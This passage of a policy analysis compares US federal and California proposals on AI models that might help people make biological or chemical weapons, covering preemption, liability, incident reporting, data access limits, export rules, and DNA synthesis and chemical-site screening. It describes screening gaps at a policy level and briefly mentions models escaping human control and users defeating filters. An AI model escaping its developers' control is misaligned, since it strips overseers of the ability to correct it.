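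The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike a negligence suit, such a request would not require an injury. In the first test case, the secretary could demand the company's test records after police arrested the novice. The company might still fully satisfy the request if it had taken reasonable care over the filter that failed.

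Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He did not mention chemical weapons, and neither did the Senate aide who gave Rozen examples of the risks. This may only be shorthand, but if the bill followed those words, developers' federal duty to prevent help with biological weapons such as anthrax would not extend to chemical weapons such as nerve agents.

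A power to block release would be most useful against open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies afterward. It would also be the hardest of these powers to use well. An official would have to decide how much help makes a model unsafe, based on evidence that specialists disagree about, and then defend the decision before a judge who may not be able to discuss the classified parts in open court. The company would argue that the government had suppressed a model because of the text it produced. The right to go to court partly answers that objection, but a model delayed six months by litigation may be obsolete by the time the company wins.

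Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the main dispute is over who should test the models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could aid the development of biological or nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department already has CAISI for such tests. The laboratories have an advantage in testing for weapons assistance because they employ people who may lawfully see classified weapons data. Cantwell later released her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

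The Senate talks have produced no published text and had stalled by late September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the November election. No agreement appears to have followed.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no exemption for developers with low revenue. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

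The bill falls short of a licence because it requires companies to have their models tested but does not say the models must pass. A company could submit its chatbot, learn that it had coached a tester through making a toxin, and release it anyway. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Even so, the government would know about every such model before the public could use it, which voluntary agreements do not guarantee. The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but they do not seem to have got one.

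The fourth proposal comes from Anthropic, a company it would regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier labs to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and would put evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, which would let it act before a model is released. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

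The waiting period concerns AI systems that improve AI, and would do little to stop a novice from getting weapons help from a chatbot. The evaluators could matter more, because someone who works inside the company and can see its systems might notice months before an auditor's next visit that a biology filter has stopped running. But only frontier labs would have evaluators, and the evaluators' value would depend on what the law required them to look for and whom they could tell.

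Amodei's proposal is an outline, not a bill, and Congress has not adopted it. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Newsweek reported that Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, made a similar complaint about technology executives in general. Anthropic would gain if the rules kept out smaller rivals, but it would have to accept government staff in its offices and a veto over its training runs, which a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to seek. Amodei has said he will argue for strong guardrails at both the state and federal levels.

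| | House draft | Senate draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $50 million, with the heavier duties above $500 million | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Duty on weapons assistance | Assess the risk, publish safeguards and submit them to an outside audit | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks, including biological weapons | Submit the model to federal testing before release |
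| Who can stop a release | A court, if an attorney general proves a violation | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Release is unlawful for a company that stays out of the programme |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None reported | At least $1 million a day |
| State law | Displaces rules on model development for three years | Displaces rules on certain risks, including biological weapons | Stays in force |

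All of these proposals need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In September, before the election, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", as Solender reports, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation.

### The test cases under the House draft

Under the state acts, the arrested novice's conversation is almost certainly not a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the House draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm. The draft would therefore remove the biggest obstacle to reporting the conversation.

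Whether the company would have to report then depends on whether a failed safeguard counts as an incident. If it does, the company would have to tell CAISI within 15 days of discovering the conversation, or within 24 hours if people were still in danger of dying when it was discovered. The company could argue that there was no catastrophic risk because the novice meant to poison only a dozen colleagues. That argument is weaker than it would be under SB 53, which requires more than 50 casualties from a single incident. The draft drops the single-incident requirement and seems to let casualties from separate poisonings be added together, and a filter that fails for one poisoner will probably fail for others.

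So the draft would probably require a report in the first test case, provided the company knew about the conversation. If nobody there had read the log, the company would not file a report until the police contacted it. After a critical safety incident, CAISI's director could order an extra audit, in which an outsider would examine the filter while the failure was recent. State attorneys general who had asked for incident reports would also receive this one.

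The House draft would entirely exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the basic duties in California's law apply regardless of revenue. A startup could therefore train a frontier model with investors' money and publish the weights while having no duties under the draft.

Like the state acts, the draft would leave out nearly all biological models, including Evo 2, because it keeps the computing threshold and the foundation-model test.

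The draft changes little for the user abroad. A company that found the conversation might have to report it, as it would for an American user, but the draft does not change the export rules.

### Three years without state rules on development

The House draft would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper. States could still regulate how companies offer and distribute AI systems and how people use them. The draft would also preserve laws of general application and common-law claims such as negligence.

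The ban on state laws would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper reports that the federal framework and audit duties would expire on the same schedule. If Congress did nothing, developers would again be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. By then, a large developer might have gone through four or five federal audits.

A state rule on weapons safeguards could fall on either side of the line, depending on when the developer has to act.

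| State rule | Likely result under the House draft |
|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse weapons requests | Displaced |
| Test for weapons assistance before release | Displaced |
| Keep dangerous viral genomes out of a biological model's training data | Displaced |
| Keep a weapons filter running on a chatbot that residents use | Survives |
| Review flagged conversations and suspend accounts | Survives |
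| Report a failed weapons plot that involved a released model | Probably survives |
| Do not distribute a model that gives weapons assistance | Disputed |
| Weapons crimes, negligence and deceptive practices | Survive |

The dispute is over the direct prohibition, which no state has passed. A state would argue that the prohibition regulates distribution, which the draft leaves to the states, and would stress the word "specifically". The developer would reply that a model's answers depend mostly on its training, so the prohibition in effect regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this kind of problem with any state law that would force a company to change how it trains, tests or designs a model before release.

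The state has the better argument when the company runs the model itself, because the company can comply by filtering answers on its servers without changing the training. With open weights, the developer can act to prevent misuse only before release, so the same rule would apply almost entirely to development, and state power would be weakest over the models that are hardest to control after release.

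Updates cause another problem, because a company that revises its chatbot every month is always preparing the next version while the public uses the current one. If a state ordered the company to repair a broken biology filter, it might argue that the repair was work on a model it had not yet deployed. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by making the safeguard a condition of running the service on any given day, without specifying how the company must build it.

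Preemption would affect the current state acts most. The frameworks and summaries of internal-use risks they require concern work before release, so these requirements are less likely to survive than those for incident reports about released models. The Future of Privacy Forum and DLA Piper both name the three acts as likely targets.

The draft's most serious defect on weapons assistance is that it bars states from regulating the development of any AI model, while its federal duties cover only foundation models above the computing threshold, from developers with more than $50 million in revenue. For three years, New York could not require every developer of a biological model to train it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, as the Evo 2 team did by choice, and no federal rule would require it either. A clause displacing state law only for the models and developers that the federal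 duties cover would leave states free to regulate the rest.

The Senate draft divides state and federal authority by risk. Rozen reports that it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks posed by AI models, and that one aide's examples included someone using AI to design a biological weapon. It might therefore preempt a state filter rule that the House draft would leave in place because the rule concerns a running service. This preemption would be easier to defend, since the federal government would also gain a duty of care to enforce and the power to block models. But its breadth would again matter, because if it reached laws of general application, it might even affect negligence suits after an attack.

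### One national rule or several

Supporters of preemption argue that because a company trains one model and offers it in every state, the strictest state tends to set the rule for everyone. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the House draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte and Trahan also argue on safety grounds, in an article quoted by DLA Piper, that AI risks cross state lines and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code.

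In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national market for models and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and they think paperwork requirements about catastrophic risk may fail that test, especially for startups without a legal department. They point out that although California won the Supreme Court's 2023 pork case, six justices wanted to keep this balancing test and four would have used it to strike down the state's law.

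Their concern for startups is a weak objection to the acts that legislators eventually passed, whose expensive duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Their division of responsibilities between the states and the federal government also doesn't settle which should deal with weapons. They leave "fraud and other criminal activity" to the states, and making a nerve agent is a crime in every state that has a weapons statute. But a rule about a chatbot that helped someone make one could plausibly count as either policing a harmful use or regulating the national market.

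A better argument for federal control is that the people who know what would help a weapon-maker mostly work for the federal government or hold its clearances. A state official who wanted to check a developer's claim about a pathogen might not be allowed to see the evidence. Fifty states could not each build a laboratory to check such claims, and trying would be unwise because each would have to store dangerous test questions and answers.

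The case for state action rests mainly on Congress's record. By Perault and Ramaswamy's own count, states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, while Congress enacted none. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so there has been little support for blocking state laws without a federal replacement.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that states have been useful test beds. It compared six state bills and found that all of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Legislators tried stricter ideas, such as California's vetoed shutdown requirement, but dropped most of them, and the remaining duties were close to what companies already did. CSIS sees this as a blueprint for a federal law. However, the state experiments provide limited evidence, because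 states have mostly enacted the duties that companies resisted least and none has yet tested a required weapons safeguard.

CSIS also found that states still disagree about outside evaluation. Illinois requires audits, and a Michigan bill would too, but a Massachusetts bill would only require companies to disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. A national law passed in 2025 would probably have made the weaker disclosure rule the standard. The House draft includes audits partly because Illinois was free to go further.

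For weapons assistance, combining federal testing with state enforcement looks better than either alone. The House draft partly does this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and, in some circumstances, sue. It would be more convincing if it did not also stop states from regulating models it does not cover. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

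### California's new bills

Without waiting for Congress, California legislators introduced a group of AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session, and will take them up in earnest from 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from her office, says developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

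The bill would also cover more companies by defining a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). This would close the gap that SB 53's revenue test leaves for fast-growing companies. For example, a startup with $20 million in sales and a $300 million research budget would owe the full set of duties.

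*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that AB 1 would cut the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. The change would extend coverage to many open-weight models, though still not to Evo 2. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, which uses 5% of its parameters at a time, would fall just above the new threshold. The duty to assess risk appears to apply to every frontier developer, so a small company might have to test such a model for weapons assistance before the home user could download it.

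AB 1 addresses weapons assistance only as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz describes the bill as adding recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, to the risks that SB 53 already lists. If SB 53's list stays, developers would have to check for weapons assistance before release and could no longer comply merely by describing their approach to it. The bill does not appear to ban such assistance by models or require a biology filter.

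AB 1's changes to incident reporting respond to the summer's hacking. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill's wider definition of such an incident would cover the recent cases in which companies lost control of their models. But a chatbot that answers a novice's question about toxins is still under its developer's control in the ordinary sense, so the arrested novice's conversation might go unreported under AB 1 too, although an evaluator inside the company could learn of it. Legislators could close this gap with a one-sentence amendment adding failed weapons safeguards to the definition.

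The emergency power would give California something close to the Senate draft's power to block. It would also give opponents a stronger constitutional case than they have against SB 53, because an order to stop training a model in Texas would control conduct outside California. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices for controlling sales in other states. An order to stop offering the model to Californians would be much safer from such a challenge. Similarly, under the House draft's preemption clause, the state could probably suspend a model's use but not its training.

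Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has a different purpose and would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, customers and reducing risk. The state could cap the share that goes to frontier research and set a minimum for safety. A company might use the required minimum to improve its weapons filters or for something else. Mowshowitz supports both bills but considers SB 27 much more aggressive and expects good objections to its main provisions.

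Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills with Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign for AI safety laws. His sponsorship improves the bills' chances because his office would enforce them. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new rules, though that does not commit either of them to signing these bills.

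Other bills go further on different subjects. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz, and Focal News describes a measure that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. That measure would not cover a developer whose model remained under human control but explained to a customer how to make a nerve agent, and none of the new bills appears to create a similar offence for weapons assistance.

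## Proposals aimed at weapons assistance and at materials

A legislature could make weapons assistance an offence without regulating frontier AI more broadly. Other narrow changes would each close one gap, such as the lack of a duty on developers to report a plot before someone is hurt. Some proposals would make it harder to get the DNA or chemicals needed for a weapon, rather than regulate models.

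### Liability for reckless assistance

Federal weapons crimes mostly require knowledge or intent, which a company lacks when nobody there has read the user's conversation with the model. Lawmakers could instead punish recklessness, which California's new bills do not do. A prosecutor would have to prove that a model substantially helped someone who was trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, and that the company released the model, or kept it running, despite knowing of a serious risk that it would give such help. The offence would not require an injury.

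The proposal would matter most when someone runs a downloaded model at home. If a developer's own tests showed that its model could coach a beginner through making a toxin, and the developer published the weights anyway, a prosecutor could charge the developer without showing that it knew of any particular user. A company whose chatbot was used by a novice would probably be safe from such a charge if it had built filters to deal with the risk, but less so if its staff had known for months that the filters didn't work.

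The offence could favour developers that never test their models, because they don't know what tests would show. To address this, legislators could also require tests, or add a civil duty for developers who should have known of the danger. It is also unsettled whether free speech protections allow a state to punish someone for recklessly giving instructions.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on AI and biological threats, describes two options for civil liability, one of which is a duty of care that covers risk assessment, testing and safety protocols. If a public official could enforce this duty before anyone was injured, it would apply to the novice's chatbot, and a court could ask whether a careful developer would have tested the filter more thoroughly. The company might still win, because a filter can fail without anyone being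 careless.

The other option is strict liability, which some lawyers compare to the old rule on wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however well they built the cage. Supporters argue that a developer can't fully control a model either, since the same question can produce different answers. That reasoning better fits a model that does something its user never asked for than one that answers a poisoner's questions. Under strict liability, people injured by the home user would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but the rule would do nothing in the novice's case. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues themselves treat lawsuits as a backstop to safety requirements.

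### Reports before anyone is hurt

The same report recommends that Congress require AI developers, cloud companies and relevant research institutions to report serious biological incidents. These would include evidence of malicious use, safeguard failures, unauthorised access to a sensitive model, and tests that reveal a dangerous capability. A federal body would keep the reports in a secure database, send Congress anonymised lessons from them, and could fine companies that did not comply.

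The company whose model the arrested novice used would have to report both the failed filter and the apparent plot. The developer of the home user's model would never see the conversation, but it would have to report a dangerous capability it had found in its own tests. The proposal covers only biological incidents, so companies would not have to report a plot to make a nerve agent unless Congress added chemical weapons, which would take only a few words.

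Such a duty could swamp the government with reports about innocent people. Toxicologists and crime novelists also ask about poisons, and a company that can be fined for failing to report but not for over-reporting will report whatever it has. American financial firms, which must report suspicious transactions, file millions of reports a year. The report limits the duty to "material" incidents, but this helps only if the law defines the word. Congress could require a report about a user only when the model gave substantial help and a reviewer had reason to think that the user wanted a weapon. Reports of failed safeguards raise fewer privacy concerns, because a company can disclose that a filter stopped working without naming anyone.

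Congress would also have to decide whether companies must search for plots. Under the federal law on child sexual abuse images, online services must report what they find but need not search for it. A similar rule for weapons would protect privacy, but it would give companies another reason not to read flagged conversations. Compulsory searches would face a constitutional challenge, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and courts may treat a search that the government forces a company to make as one of them.

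### Biological models below the compute threshold

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to authorise binding rules for models below the compute threshold that have advanced biological capabilities or were trained on biological data. This would change the biological model user's case more than any other proposal, because the university laboratory that built the tool would have federal safety duties for the first time.

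The report suggests four questions for evaluators. Two of them suit chatbots: whether a model helps non-experts overcome their lack of laboratory experience, and whether it can produce usable protocols. Evo 2 generates genetic sequences and can't explain a procedure, so it could pass both tests and still be dangerous in the hands of a trained scientist. The other two questions, about improving a pathogen and getting around existing controls, fit biological models better.

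A capability trigger would require a laboratory to run expensive tests to learn whether the law applied. A training-data trigger is easier to apply but could cover thousands of harmless protein tools, as well as every chatbot trained on biology papers. Legislators could combine the two by using training data to decide which laboratories must run the tests. A laboratory knows from the start whether its data include viruses that infect people, and one that left them out, as the Evo 2 team did, would have no further obligations.

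But other people can later train a model on the excluded data if its weights are public. The developers of Evo 1, an earlier model, also left out some viral data but published the weights. Other researchers then trained the model further on the missing data, and it became significantly better at predicting traits such as virulence. A rule about the original training data would therefore offer little protection once the weights were public. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend mandatory standards for releasing the weights of biological models, with a documented risk assessment beforehand.

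Developers can also keep a model's weights private and offer remote access, which lets them notice odd patterns of queries, ask for more identification or cut off a user. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons risks, published a framework with four levels of risk for biological tools. It specifies what a developer should check about the user, the institution and the project at each level, and distinguishes remote access from a full download.

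Scientists object that such limits slow research and make results harder to reproduce. Google DeepMind faced these objections when it first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only through a website. It later released the code and let eligible noncommercial researchers request the weights. A university laboratory may not be able to afford that kind of vetting, so the Harvard report proposes that the federal government host the tools and monitor their use.

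The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 proposes a milder measure, an advisory group that would monitor biological models and warn EU institutions about any that might pose "biological systemic risk".

### Limits on the most dangerous data

A model can't learn from data that its developer can't get. In February 2026 a group of university researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a small set of new biological data, mainly data that help to predict or design traits such as how easily a pathogen spreads. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe its five tiers:

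1. Anyone can use the data.
2. Users register, and the host monitors what they do.
3. Users prove their identity and their connection to an institution.
4. Someone approves each research project in advance.
5. The government reviews the results and strictly controls any model trained on the data.

Scientists would analyse the most sensitive data on a secure server and could not download them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) already does something similar to protect the privacy of people whose genetic data it holds. A committee approves requests for the more sensitive data sets, and researchers can use some of them only in the cloud.

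In the third test case, these limits might prevent the laboratory from building a model that could produce the dangerous design, or lead it to build one under close supervision. They would also make it harder to retrain an open-weight model at home, but would have little effect on chatbots that explain published methods.

Most pathogen genomes are already public and can't be withdrawn, so the proposal would leave existing data alone and focus on new data from experiments that link a genetic change to its effect. Such data are much scarcer than genomes and more useful for designing a more dangerous pathogen. This approach seems sensible, although Sherwood-Randall and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet fully know which data create the most risk. They recommend fast approval for accredited researchers because restrictions could delay vaccine work during an outbreak.

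A funding condition would be the easiest version to defend under the First Amendment, because the government would set terms for work it pays for. A law that stopped a private laboratory from publishing its own results would look much more like a prior restraint.

### Clearer export rules and protection for testers

Under a proposal in Just Security, the Commerce and State Departments would explain how export rules apply to a chatbot's answers. They would enforce those rules strictly for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibly for ordinary dual-use information. They would not demand perfect compliance, because users can defeat any filter, and would reward companies that built strong internal controls.

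This would turn a developer's vague liability into a practical duty when the user is abroad. Guidance might call for blocking unpublished methods for producing listed pathogens unless the developer had verified who was asking, and for less caution about general laboratory advice. Nothing would change for Americans asking from within the United States.

Developers worry that foreign competitors without similar rules would win their customers. Just Security recommends that agencies consider whether foreign models can provide the same information, as export law allows them to do for particular items. This test is fair for radar parts, but for pathogens agencies should ask for proof that foreign models can provide the information. Otherwise, a company could point to any badly protected foreign chatbot as a reason to drop its own filters.

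The second part of the proposal concerns safety testers, who may need a licence to share dangerous answers with foreign colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to promise to decide on testing licences by a fixed deadline, and to confirm that genuine testing does not count as supporting a weapons programme. They also propose an exemption for approved organisations that work with specialists from low-risk countries. Those organisations would have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and undergo periodic audits. The exemption would also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since evaluators usually run them at the same time.

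An exemption could let a careless or dishonest tester pass dangerous information abroad. The audits and staff checks reduce that risk. The present rules also have a drawback, since they can keep a British virologist from examining a model that a novice in Ohio can use freely. This looks like the easiest of these changes to information law, because both departments could issue the guidance without Congress.

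### How DNA synthesis screening works

Someone who wants to make a virus from a digital sequence needs physical genetic material. Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can buy benchtop synthesizers that print it on site. Screening is meant to stop a dangerous order before the company ships it.

The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes how suppliers usually screen gene synthesis orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of known organisms. It flags a "sequence of concern" if the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the same stretch also occurs in something unregulated. The supplier then checks whether the customer belongs to a real scientific institution and has a legitimate use for the material. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order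 and reports it.

Screening software detects dangerous sequences fairly well. In a 2025 comparison, each of six tools caught more than 95% of those in a federal test set. The comparison did not measure whether suppliers use the tools or what they do after a warning. A 2025 survey identified more than 700 suppliers and manufacturers worldwide, and only 69 confirmed that they screen. Members of the main industry group, who have agreed to screen, represent about 80% of global capacity, so the gap is mostly among smaller firms. But the committee cites a study in which researchers placed test orders and found that neither membership nor a supplier's own assurance reliably kept dangerous sequences from going to fake companies or home addresses.

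Novel designs are harder to detect, because software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens may miss a sequence that a biological model has changed substantially. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend also screening for what a sequence does. That would help most in the third test case, but it depends on predicting the function of unfamiliar DNA, which scientists can do only imperfectly.

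### The new federal policy

Federal screening rules have always depended on funding. A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal life sciences grants to buy only from suppliers that said they screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days. They finished on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

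The new policy phases in until October 2027 and is considerably stricter. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't cleared. NIST will test suppliers itself, whereas the old framework relied on their own statements. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

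These requirements don't apply to buyers without federal funding. Someone using a biological model at a federally funded university would have to buy from a certified supplier, but the arrested novice and the home user would not. Many suppliers may screen all customers for convenience, but a firm whose customers have no federal funding has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms that specialists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none would see the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get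 enough money to do so much work so quickly. Endy and Esvelt still welcomed the policy as progress.

### California's AB 1864

California has closed part of the private-buyer gap. Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). The law bars suppliers from making synthetic DNA in California, or selling it to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and say so on a public website. The same applies to manufacturers of benchtop machines. Where the framework says a supplier "should" do something, the law requires it.

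The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but its strictest parts start on 13 October 2027. Until then, suppliers need to screen only sequences of 200 or more nucleotides. After that, the threshold drops to 50, and suppliers must also screen for sequences known to make an organism dangerous, even if the organism isn't on a federal list. They must also check whether separate orders from one customer could fit together, though a supplier still can't see what the customer has ordered from a competitor.

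Legislators tied the law to the September 2024 version of the framework and ruled out automatic updates. This stops a future president from weakening California's standard, but it leaves the state relying on suppliers' own assurances while the federal government moves to independent testing. California's legislature would have to amend the law to adopt the new federal standard.

The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation. Six weeks without screening could cost a supplier $210,000, enough to matter to a small firm. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $2.3 million a year on enforcement, including $1 million for outside experts. If legislators provide that money, the state could test suppliers by placing its own orders.

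AB 1864 would change the first test case if the novice lived in California and needed synthetic DNA. The supplier would have to screen the order even though the novice had no federal grant. If the novice lived in Nevada and the supplier made the DNA outside California, the bill would not require screening. When Newsom vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021, he asked whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to address an international problem. A national law would be better, but Congress has not passed one. The Senate committee received no opposition to AB 1864.

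### The synthesis bill in Congress

The leading bill, S. 3741, is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules on gene synthesis. The rules would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, whoever pays for the research, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Auditors would inspect suppliers, and testers would try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers' screening.

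The bill would also have suppliers support a system for detecting split orders without exposing customers' private data, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. The summary lists maximum civil penalties of $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.

| | Federal policy of November 2026 | California's AB 1864 | S. 3741 |
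|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Those by recipients of federal life sciences funding | Sales to Californians, and anything made in the state | Sales by any supplier to US customers |
| Who checks suppliers | NIST | Suppliers vouch for themselves, and the attorney general can sue | Auditors and testers under federal rules |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Up to $5,000 a day | Up to $750,000 for a company |
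| Status | In force in stages until October 2027 | Signed; strictest parts start in October 2027 | Not passed |

The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists three large suppliers, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, among the bill's supporters. They already screen orders, which costs money and causes delays, and a universal rule would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, which here would mean rules that suit the big firms and burden new ones. Independent testing of every supplier, including the big ones, would reduce that risk.

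A buyer could also turn to a foreign supplier. The bill would cover foreign companies that sell to Americans, and Hopkins expects many to adopt screening everywhere to keep access to the US market. A buyer abroad could still buy from a company with no American customers.

S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have advanced, so it will probably lapse in January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and wants Congress to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. It also wants the Commerce Department to write the rules within a year.

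### Chemical facilities since 2023

DNA screening does not address chemical weapons. The nearest federal equivalent for chemicals was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme, which Congress created in 2006. Companies had to report to the government any site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then ranked the sites by risk. Roughly 3,200 high-risk sites needed an approved security plan that covered theft prevention as well as fences and computer systems. CISA also checked the names of people with access against a terrorism watchlist.

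The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage in the Senate. CISA lost the power to require plans, inspect sites or compare names with the watchlist, and has since offered companies voluntary advice. Congress does not appear to have restored the programme.

The simplest proposal is to renew the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, as the House voted to do. Other federal safety rules mostly address accidents, and a company can't search the terrorism watchlist itself. Critics can argue that those safety rules already cover many of the same sites and that companies already have good commercial reasons to guard their chemicals.

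Renewal would help with only some of the plots in the test cases. Carol Anne Bond, whose conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2014, stole one chemical from the manufacturer where she worked and bought another online. The facility programme was designed to prevent theft from large sites and did not require retailers to examine small orders from the public. No general federal rule requires sellers of ordinary chemicals to screen customers as DNA suppliers do. Such a rule would be hard to write, because many dangerous chemicals have everyday uses and people without laboratories can have good reasons to buy them.

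### Whether controls on materials are enough

The federal government's AI Action Plan emphasizes DNA screening over rules for models, and there are good reasons for that choice. Instructions cause harm only if someone obtains the materials to follow them. Screening works the same way whether the buyer used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it can stop someone running a model at home, where its developer can no longer intervene. It also raises far fewer free speech problems, and suppliers have fewer orders to check than the millions of questions a chatbot answers each day.

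This argument is strongest for a novice who needs synthetic DNA. It is weaker for a trained scientist, who may be able to start from an organism already in the laboratory. It fails for a user abroad who works for a foreign government, since Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect government programmes to get around commercial controls. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that neither safeguards on models nor traditional screening is enough, because people can modify open models and AI-designed sequences can escape detection.

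In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people attempted a biological attack and DNA screening stopped 90% of them, 100 would get through. If a model's filters also stopped 90%, independently of the screening, only 10 would. The actual benefit of adding filters would be smaller because the two safeguards are not independent: someone persistent enough to defeat a filter is also more likely to find a careless supplier. Filters would still be worth having, especially before October 2027, while the stricter screening rules are not yet fully in force.

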